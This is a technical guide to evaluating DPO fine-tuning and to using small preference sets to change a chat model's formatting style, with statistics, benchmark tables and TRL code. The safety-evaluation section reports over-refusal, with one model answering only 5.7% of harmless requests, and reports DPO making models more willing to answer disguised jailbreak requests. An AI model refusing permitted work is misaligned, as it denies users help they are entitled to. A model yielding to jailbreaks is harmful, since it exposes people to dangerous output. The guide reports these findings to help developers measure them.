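With a beta of 0.1 and a lead of 10, the loss on the pair has to fall from 0.69 to 0.31 to correct the ranking. With a lead of 50, it has to fall to 0.007, and training normally stops long before that. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

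A low ranking accuracy therefore doesn't mean DPO has failed. The win rate against another model is a better measure of success. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the weights were close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. *AMaPO* (2025) accordingly treats ranking accuracy as a predictor of performance only within a certain range of KL divergence.

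*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives two reasons why a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate. First, training can shift probability to bad answers outside the dataset. Second, even if the training answers come from the current policy, the loss can rise as the policy favours the better answer more strongly. If judges prefer one answer 73% of the time, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1, and increasing the margin further would raise both the loss and the win rate.

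The loss is a poor guide to which settings to choose, as well as to when to stop. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) used TRL to train five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and beta. It rated each combination from 0 (the best for that model) to 1 (the worst). The combination with the lowest validation loss had an average rating of 0.62 on chat benchmarks, and for the smallest model it was the worst one. Comparing only runs with the same beta didn't make the loss reliable.

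For the 4-billion-parameter model, Mahadik and colleagues estimate that the best combination would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. The worst combinations made the model worse than its SFT starting point.

The log can still help rule out bad checkpoints. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports on 16 DPO settings for an agent that uses external tools. In these settings, checking whether the chosen answers' implicit reward stayed positive was a better way to judge checkpoints than looking at the margin or the accuracy.

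### Comparing answers side by side

The starting and tuned models both answer the same held-out prompts, with the system message and sampling settings planned for real use. The system message can change the result. In the tool-using agent, an adapter trained without the final system's prompt lowered the score from 0.349 to 0.296 when run with that prompt.

A person or an LLM judge then sees the two answers without the models' names and picks one. The question put to the judge should name the quality that training was meant to improve. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) asked GPT-4o which answer was more harmless, or more human-like, and required it to write a one-sentence comparison before choosing.

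Some judges favour an answer because of its position. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first answer by 4.74%. Putting the answers in random order stops this from helping one model, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. A better method is to judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If the same answer wins both times, it counts as a win, and if the verdict changes, the pair counts as a tie. This doubles the number of judgements, but the two verdicts on each pair still count as only one comparison.

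### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the tuned model wins 115 of 200 comparisons, a win rate of 57.5%. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of prompts, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.575 \times 0.425}{200}} \approx 0.035.$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed win rate, from about 51% to 64%. The tuned model is probably better, but the improvement could be very small. With 113 wins instead of 115, the interval would include 50%.

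A tie counts as half a win. With 90 wins, 60 losses and 50 ties, the win rate is again 57.5%, but the interval narrows slightly, to between 52% and 63%.

The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the true difference shrinks. The table shows how many would give an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes 50%.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
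| 52% | 4,900 |

Each comparison should use a different prompt. Four answers to each of 50 prompts provide less information than one answer to each of 200, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

An unreliable judge also makes a real improvement harder to detect. Suppose people would prefer the tuned model 60% of the time, and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time, the figure that Geng and colleagues cite for GPT-4. If the judge's errors affect both models equally, the measured win rate will be 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35, or 53%. Distinguishing 53% from an even split takes about 2,200 comparisons, compared with about 190 for 60%. A few hundred careful human judgements may therefore be more useful than a much larger number from a weak judge.

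### Biases in LLM judges

More comparisons reduce random error, but they do not remove a judge's consistent biases. In *MTalk-Bench*, LLM judges favoured longer answers by 17.3% and people by 12.9%, so people share part of the judges' preference for length. The bias also varies by task. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found only a weak relation between answer length and score, and the top-rated answers were shorter than those one grade below.

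Formatting can have a larger effect. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), human annotators chose a Markdown version over plain prose 57% of the time, while four of five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure comes from only two annotators and 30 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If training was not meant to change the formatting, a developer can remove the Markdown from both answers before judging.

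LLM judges may also favour text that resembles their own. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists this as a known bias, and Curci and colleagues cite similar findings. This is a particular risk in DPO because the same judge may have labelled the training pairs. The policy has then learned that judge's preferences, and a high win rate from that judge may show little else. A judge from another model family provides a more independent test.

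Mahadik and colleagues compared the rankings from a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge. For models of 1.7 billion parameters or more, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because its answers differed too little. Agreement between two judges is reassuring, but they could still share a bias. People can check for this by judging about 100 of the same pairs without knowing which model wrote which answer.

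### Controlling for length

Because DPO often makes answers longer, a raw win rate can mix better writing with more writing. One correction is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\Delta L.$$

Here *p* is the probability that the tuned model wins, and Δ*L* is how many tokens longer its answer is than the starting model's. Setting Δ*L* to zero gives the estimated win rate for answers of equal length, σ(*a*). Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4 per 100 tokens. If the tuned model's answers are all 100 tokens longer, its expected win rate is 62%, but at equal length it would be 52%. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the same principle with a more detailed regression.

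The length-controlled win rate is reliable only if the answer lengths vary enough. If nearly every tuned answer is much longer than the starting model's, the regression has to extrapolate to equal length. The correction can also remove credit for real improvements, such as adding a necessary explanation that the starting model left out. It makes sense to report the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and both models' average answer lengths.

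### Regression tests

A tuned model can win most comparisons and still have lost an ability that the prompts did not test. A basic set of tests could include MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for reasoning and IFEval for following precise instructions. The free program `lm-evaluation-harness` runs all three. The starting model should be tested with the same settings, because published scores often come from different prompts or scoring rules.

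Small changes in benchmark scores may be noise. The Olmo 3 developers ran their benchmarks three times on each of 14 models and measured how much the scores varied. The last column below is twice the standard error of the difference between two single runs, which is a rough threshold for a real change.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | Change that is probably real |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 points |
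| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.5 points |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.5 points |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.48 | 4.2 points |

These thresholds cover only the randomness in generating and judging answers. Training again with a different random seed could change the scores further.

In *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter thinking model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6 but lowered its IFEval score from 83.9 to 80.6. Both changes exceed the thresholds. Checking only AlpacaEval would have missed the drop in IFEval.

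Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks are better for detecting damage than for choosing between settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that they often ranked the settings differently from one another, whereas chat benchmarks mostly agreed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a learning rate of 4e-7 scored best on chat benchmarks, but 2e-6 scored best on the other benchmarks as a group.

XSTest tests refusals with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. A model that refused everything would score 44% and one that answered everything would score 56%, so the two kinds of prompt need separate scores.

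DPO can lower refusal rates even when the preference pairs favour refusing. A team could easily miss such a drop, as the results for two Olmo Instruct models show. The table gives the percentage of correct responses before and after DPO.

| Test | Correct response | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Respond safely to a harmful request | 87.7 | 94.3 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
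| DoAnythingNow | Refuse a harmful request that uses a well-known trick | 90.0 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 84.9 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | Refuse a disguised harmful request | 80.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 51.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | Answer a harmless request in a similar style | 88.1 | 96.4 | 86.9 | 99.6 |

Both models became more willing to answer disguised requests, whether harmless or harmful. They would seem to have become safer if we looked only at the HarmBench score. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose only from 89.5 to 89.9 because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

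A high average safety score can also hide excessive refusals. K2-V2, another model in the comparison, had a higher average than any of the 32-billion-parameter thinking models. It refused 99.6% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones.

### Reading samples

Benchmarks do not measure every fault that users notice, so a developer can also keep a fixed set of about 30 prompts and read the answers from the starting model and several checkpoints. Some prompts should cover the behaviour that training was meant to change, and others ordinary requests where nothing should change. Common faults include stock openings, invented details and answers that continue after the task is done. Hiding which checkpoint wrote each answer helps, because people tend to find the improvement they expect.

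The Olmo 3 developers call this a "vibe test" and used it to help choose checkpoints. They started reinforcement learning for their Instruct model from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe test.

A small sample can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a sample of 30 answers has a 21% chance of containing no example of it. If the fault affects 1%, the chance is 74%. Once a developer suspects a particular fault, a simple search over several hundred answers gives a better estimate of how common it is.

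### Choosing the checkpoint to keep

When you pick the checkpoint with the highest win rate, that win rate overstates the checkpoint's quality. If eight checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting model, and each goes through a separate set of 200 comparisons, the best will have a win rate of about 55% on average by chance alone. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises the same concern about selection bias in SFT. The solution is to use one set of prompts to choose the checkpoint and another to confirm the result.

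Judging every checkpoint of every run takes a lot of compute. Evaluation used 10% to 20% of the Olmo 3 team's computing budget during development. Early results can reduce the amount of judging needed. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.76 to 0.90 for models of up to 8 billion parameters, and at 0.63 for the 14-billion-parameter model. These correlations are high enough to drop the weakest settings early, but not to choose the best one.

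A workable rule for a small project has five steps:

1. Before training, set the largest acceptable loss on each regression test and the largest acceptable change in answer length.
2. Compare five to eight checkpoints with the starting model on the same 200 prompts. Keep those whose length-controlled win rate is within 5 points of the best, since a smaller gap could easily be chance.
3. Run the regression tests on these checkpoints and drop any that exceed the limits.
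4. Read samples from the rest. If none is clearly better, choose the earliest, because further training brings a risk of over-optimisation.
5. Compare that checkpoint with the starting model on about 400 new prompts, which gives an interval of roughly 5 points either side. If the interval includes 50%, keep the starting model or collect more comparisons.

The earliest checkpoint is the better choice only when checkpoints perform equally well. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), the evaluation loss in three fine-tuning runs was lowest near step 600, but two of the three agents completed their tasks most accurately at step 1,396. Stopping at the lowest loss would have produced a less accurate agent in both cases.

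## Changing a model's style with a small preference set

DPO is well suited to changing a model's style, such as switching from bullet points to plain prose, because the model's usual answers can serve as the rejected responses in the preference pairs. The number of pairs needed depends on how much of the model has to change.

### Why style may be quick to change

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, and later training mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to users.

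Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the idea by comparing chat models with the base models behind them. For each token a chat model wrote, they checked where the base model ranked it, given the same preceding text. Across 1,000 examples with Llama 2, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", set the tone or structure of the answer. The chat and base models' predictions differed most near the start of the answer.

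This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model is always given the chat model's opening. After "Here are some", both models may write a list, even if the base model would never have begun that way. But the result still suggests that a few early tokens settle the form of everything after them. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) supports this. When a 70-billion-parameter base model had low confidence in its next word, a small chat model supplied one, and a few such words were enough to narrow the base model's output to the range typical of chat models.

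Other work shows that style and substance are hard to separate. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that the part of alignment that was simplest to extract was mostly restyling, but the step-by-step structure it added also made answers correct more often. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training altered weights in early layers and affected the quality of a model's judgements. There is good evidence that a model can learn a new style, but not that a developer can change the style without changing anything else.

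### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs, but the validation loss stopped improving after about 6,000. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, although the weights barely changed. The vectors that promote toxic words were still in the model, but its internal state activated them less. The researchers brought the toxic behaviour back by reactivating them.

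Earlier researchers attributed DPO's reduction in toxicity mainly to a small group of "toxic neurons". Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this on four models and found that those neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread across the network.

If DPO affects formatting in a similar way to toxicity, a model trained to avoid lists can still write them. That helps when a user asks for a list, but the model may also go back to using lists when nobody asks for them.

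Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, describe a further result, from Raina and colleagues, that DPO approximately adds one fixed vector *d* to the model's hidden state *h*, whatever the prompt:

$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha d.$$

The approximation is rough for long answers because it was derived for a choice between two single tokens. If it holds even loosely, a model that learns to avoid lists on ordinary questions will also tend to avoid them when a user wants one. The preference data therefore needs examples of both cases.

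### How little data can teach a format

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every answer containing lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in formatting, the model chose the one with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data (about 500 pairs at most), raised that rate to 77.5%. For bold text, adding the same proportion of pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

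The researchers used the added pairs to train a reward model, not to train the policy directly with DPO. When they used reward models like these to label data for DPO, the policy produced more lists and bold text than before, even with the reward model whose training data had no such formatting.

Training on a small style set can also damage a model. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B with 549 pairs, 378 of them about style. The chosen answers in the style pairs were analyses of about 200 words, and the rejected ones were shortened versions without the figures and dates. Training used length-normalised DPO with an SFT term and ran for 180 updates, each on eight pairs. The table shows the average change in accuracy over eight runs.

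| Task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Extract three facts as JSON (a structured data format) | −0.6 |
| Write a tool call as JSON | −3.5 |
| Reply with one of five fixed labels | −30 |

Performance fell most on the label task, whose short answers were the least like the long chosen responses. Because there were only three tasks, Yuan does not claim that this mismatch caused the drop. The style pairs also differed in content and length, so the model learned more than style from them.

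When outputs are scored by strict text matching, a change of style can look like a loss of ability. Partway through training, this method gave an accuracy of 62% on the extraction task, but the true figure was 99%. Most of the "errors" were harmless variations, such as "1" for "Item 1".

### Training a persona

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) give the most complete public recipe for changing a model's manner. They trained three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to adopt 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with these statements in its instructions, and its answers became the chosen responses. The model being trained answered the same prompts without instructions, and its answers became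 the rejected responses.

They trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter with a batch size of 32, a beta of 0.1, an SFT term weighted at 0.1 and an extra KL penalty. They then ran a round of SFT on texts in which the new persona described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

Maiya and colleagues then told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a persona only through a system message often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained models kept theirs better on average. This is a harsh test of prompting, since few users try to break a persona.

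A second test is closer to ordinary use. The original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model wrote the next reply. A classifier then guessed the persona. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
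| DPO, then SFT | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

After DPO alone, the models more often copied the style of the earlier reply. The extra SFT data included ten-turn conversations, which may have helped, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

In the paper's results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with one benevolent persona and to 47.4 with another. Both falls are more than four times the standard error of the difference. The paper nevertheless reports little or no loss of general ability except with a deliberately harmful persona.

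### DPO compared with SFT for style

A developer who has good chosen answers could run SFT on them instead of using DPO. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) compares the two methods for training an 8-billion-parameter model to reframe how people explain events in their lives. SFT used only the chosen answers from the DPO pairs. An LLM judge scored the results on four measures, where higher is better.

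| Measure | Change after SFT | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in explanation | +0.08 | +0.50 |
| Catastrophising | +0.12 | +0.32 |
| Coping | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Coherence | −0.19 | +0.08 |

DPO did better on every measure, but both methods used the same hyperparameters, which may suit one better than the other. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a preliminary test. A model stayed wordy and flattering after SFT, then learned to reply with Socratic questions when trained with DPO.

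DPO works less well for removing particular words. In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues tried to rid Gemma 3 12B of thousands of overused phrases. The name "Elara" appeared in the model's stories about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. Each DPO training pair contrasted the first token of an unwanted phrase with one alternative. DPO removed 80% to 82% of the phrases but lowered a writing-quality score by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Their own method, which raises several alternatives at once and penalises changes to all other tokens, removed 83% to 92% and kept quality within 1% of the starting level. Software can also block a fixed list of phrases without training, by backing up and choosing again whenever one appears. This removed all of them but slowed generation by 69% to 96%.

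### When an instruction is enough

The simplest way to change a model's style is to ask for the style you want. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) told 12 chat models to write essays in flowing prose without Markdown, the markup behind headings, bullets and bold text. Eleven stopped using Markdown completely, and the twelfth nearly did. Subtler habits were harder to remove. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words without the instruction and 9.1 with it.

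These were single essays, but *SEQUOR* (2026) found that models followed even one instruction less accurately as a conversation went on. Training makes sense when the model follows the instruction less reliably over a long conversation, when the instruction doesn't remove the habit, or when other people will run the model with their own system messages.

### An illustrative project: answers in plain prose

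Suppose a developer wants Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open chat model, to answer in paragraphs without lists, headings, bold text or emojis unless the user asks for them. The developer has already tried an instruction, but the model gradually stops following it. The numbers below are planned values, not results.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1,500 | Prose rewrite | Model's own answer |
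| Later turn in a conversation | 300 | Prose rewrite | Model's own answer |
| Request for a list, table or JSON | 200 | Model's own answer | Prose rewrite |

The developer uses another 200 pairs, in the same proportions, for evaluation during training. If the model's own answer to an ordinary question is already plain prose, the developer should replace that pair, because the model can't learn anything about formatting from it.

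Half of the conversations should have lists in the earlier replies, so that the model learns to write prose even when the text above is full of bullet points.

The dataset includes 200 requests for lists because, if lists appeared only in rejected answers, the policy that minimises the loss would never write one. In these pairs the list is the preferred answer, which teaches the model to write lists only when the user asks for them.

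The model can do the rewriting itself, with an instruction like this:

```
Rewrite the answer below as plain paragraphs. Keep every fact,
example and warning, in the same order. Add nothing, and keep
the length about the same. Reply with the rewritten answer only.
```

A different model would tend to use different words, and DPO could learn those instead of the intended style, as with the fixed pairs of models that Curci and colleagues tested. The last sentence of the instruction also matters, because if many rewrites opened with "Here is the rewritten answer", the policy would soon learn to open that way. Someone should read about 100 pairs and check that the rewrites have lost no facts.

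### Settings, time and cost

The training script is the same as for any LoRA run in TRL, with these settings:

```python
settings = DPOConfig(
    output_dir="plain-prose",
    num_train_epochs=1,
    learning_rate=5e-5,
    beta=0.1,
    max_length=4096,
    per_device_train_batch_size=4,
    gradient_accumulation_steps=8,
    model_init_kwargs={"dtype": "bfloat16"},
    logging_first_step=True,
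    logging_steps=5,
    eval_strategy="steps",
    eval_steps=10,
    eval_on_start=True,
    save_steps=10,
)
```

Each update uses 4 × 8 = 32 pairs, so one pass through 2,000 pairs takes 63 updates. The learning rate is 5e-5, five times what Hugging Face suggests for adapters, because the run is short. With AdamW, 63 updates at 5e-5 allow about as much total change as 313 updates at 1e-5. Yuan also used 5e-5. If the chosen answers' reward drops sharply, 2e-5 is the next value to try.

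We can estimate the training time from the number of arithmetic operations. One pass through a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training an adapter with DPO requires about four passes: one through the reference model, one through the policy, one to recompute discarded activations and one backward pass. For 4 billion weights, that is 32 billion operations per token. With 500 tokens per sequence, 2,000 pairs contain 2 million tokens, and the seven evaluations add about a third to the work.

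| Assumed speed (operations per second) | Training tokens per second | Total time | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3,100 | 14 minutes | $0.48 |
| 30 trillion | 940 | 48 minutes | $1.60 |

The first speed is about a third of the theoretical peak of an NVIDIA A100, and the second allows for less efficient software. The hourly price is also an assumption. TRL logs `num_tokens`, the number of tokens processed so far, so a developer can measure the real speed after a few updates. Writing and rewriting the answers may take longer than the training.

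### Pairs that are too similar

Pairing an answer with a rewrite of it isolates the style, because both contain the same facts. But their similarity also raises the risk that training will make the chosen answers less probable (likelihood displacement), especially when the original had little formatting to remove.

Maiya and colleagues' approach avoids this because a different model writes each chosen answer from scratch. But the chosen and rejected answers then differ in content, vocabulary and length as well as style, and DPO can learn any of these differences.

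Because a run costs so little, the developer can test whether similarity is doing harm:

1. Rank the pairs by CHES score, the measure of how similarly the model represents the two answers.
2. Train one model without the 400 most similar pairs.
3. Train another without 400 pairs picked at random. Both runs now have 1,600 pairs and 50 updates.
4. Compare `eval_rewards/chosen`, and read each model's answers to the 20 prompts whose chosen answers lost the most probability.

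If the model trained without the similar pairs gives the chosen answers a higher probability and writes better than the model trained with them, the similar pairs should be removed. If the two models are equally good, there is no reason to remove them. If the chosen answers still lose probability and the writing gets worse, adding an SFT term to the loss is a reasonable next step, because the rewrites are good enough to imitate.

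### Rewrites that are too short

Language models often condense a text when they rewrite it, even if told not to. If most of the rewrites are shorter than the originals, DPO will train the model to write shorter responses as well as to adopt the new style.

Summing log-probabilities over the tokens in each response adds to the effect. If every token's log-probability fell by 0.02, the total for a 320-token rewrite would fall by 1.6 less than the total for a 400-token original. With a beta of 0.1, the margin would grow by 0.16, even though the model had learned nothing about formatting.

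The developer can keep only pairs in which the two responses are within 10% of each other in length, with the rewrite longer in about half of the pairs. The other rewrites need a second attempt, with an instruction to restore whatever the first attempt dropped.

After training, `rewards/accuracies` should be about the same on test pairs whether the rewrite is longer or shorter than the original. A large gap, such as 95% when the rewrite is shorter and 60% when it is longer, would suggest that the model has learned a length preference. The length of the tuned model's own answers is a second check. It should be counted in words, because removing bullets and asterisks lowers the token count without removing any content.

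### Measuring style before and after

This function gives the share of answers that contain each kind of formatting, and the average number of words:

```python
import re

PATTERNS = {
    "list": r"(?m)^\s*(?:[-*•]|\d+[.)])\s+",
    "heading": r"(?m)^#{1,6}\s",
    "bold": r"\*\*[^*\n]+\*\*",
    "emoji": r"[\U0001F300-\U0001FAFF\u2600-\u27BF]",
}

def style_report(answers):
    n = len(answers)
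    report = {name: sum(bool(re.search(p, a)) for a in answers) / n
              for name, p in PATTERNS.items()}
    report["words"] = sum(len(re.findall(r"\w+", a))
                          for a in answers) / n
    return report
```

It makes sense to compare four sets of answers to the same new prompts: those from the starting model, the starting model with an instruction to use the desired style, a model trained with SFT on the chosen answers, and the DPO model. If the instruction or SFT works as well as DPO, it is the better choice because it is simpler.

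| Test | Size | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 400 prompts | Unwanted formatting in at most 1% of answers |
| Length | The same answers | Average word count within 10% of the starting model's |
| Requests for a list or table | 100 prompts | At least 95 answers in the requested form |
| JSON, code and one-word labels | 100 prompts each | No clear fall in accuracy |
| Tenth reply in a conversation | 100 conversations | Unwanted formatting in at most 3 |

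If a fault appears in none of *n* answers, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That limit is 0.75% for 400 answers and 3% for 100 conversations.

The function can't detect lists written as prose. A model may turn every bullet into a sentence that starts with "First", "Second" or "Third", or join the items with semicolons. Reading 30 answers should be enough to notice this.

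LLM judges' bias towards formatting is a particular problem here because the project removes formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. A judge with this bias would mark down the tuned model for the change its developer wanted. A fairer test is to rewrite the starting model's answers as prose, then ask the judge to compare them with the tuned model's answers on accuracy and completeness only.

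### Long conversations and requests for lists

Most of the training pairs contain a single question, so good results on single questions don't guarantee that the style will last through a longer conversation. One test is to run ten-turn scripted conversations and apply `style_report` to the replies at each turn. The starting model, given the style instruction, should go through the same scripts, because the main reason for training is to make the style last longer than it does with an instruction alone.

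The scripts should cover varied subjects, because a test made up only of coding questions could miss a problem. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drifted furthest from their usual assistant persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and only slightly in coding and writing. However, it measured the models' internal activations, not their formatting.

A harder version follows Maiya and colleagues' second test. The starting model writes the first reply, with bullets. The user then says "Tell me more", and the tuned model writes the next reply. If the tuned model also uses bullets, the training data needs more conversations with lists in the earlier replies.

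The test prompts for explicit requests should vary in how directly the user asks for a list. "Give me a bulleted list" is easy to recognise, but "What should I pack for a week of camping?" leaves the format open, so the developer has to decide whether a list or prose is right before building the pairs. In some test conversations, the user should ask for a list and then ask an ordinary question, to check that the model goes back to prose.

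If the tuned model writes prose when the user asks for a list, it may have trained for too many steps. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) adjusts the strength of an emotional style by changing the number of DPO steps, and the developer can do the same by choosing among the checkpoints saved every ten updates. The best checkpoint is the earliest one that meets all the targets. If none does, adding more requests for lists to the training data is better than training for longer.
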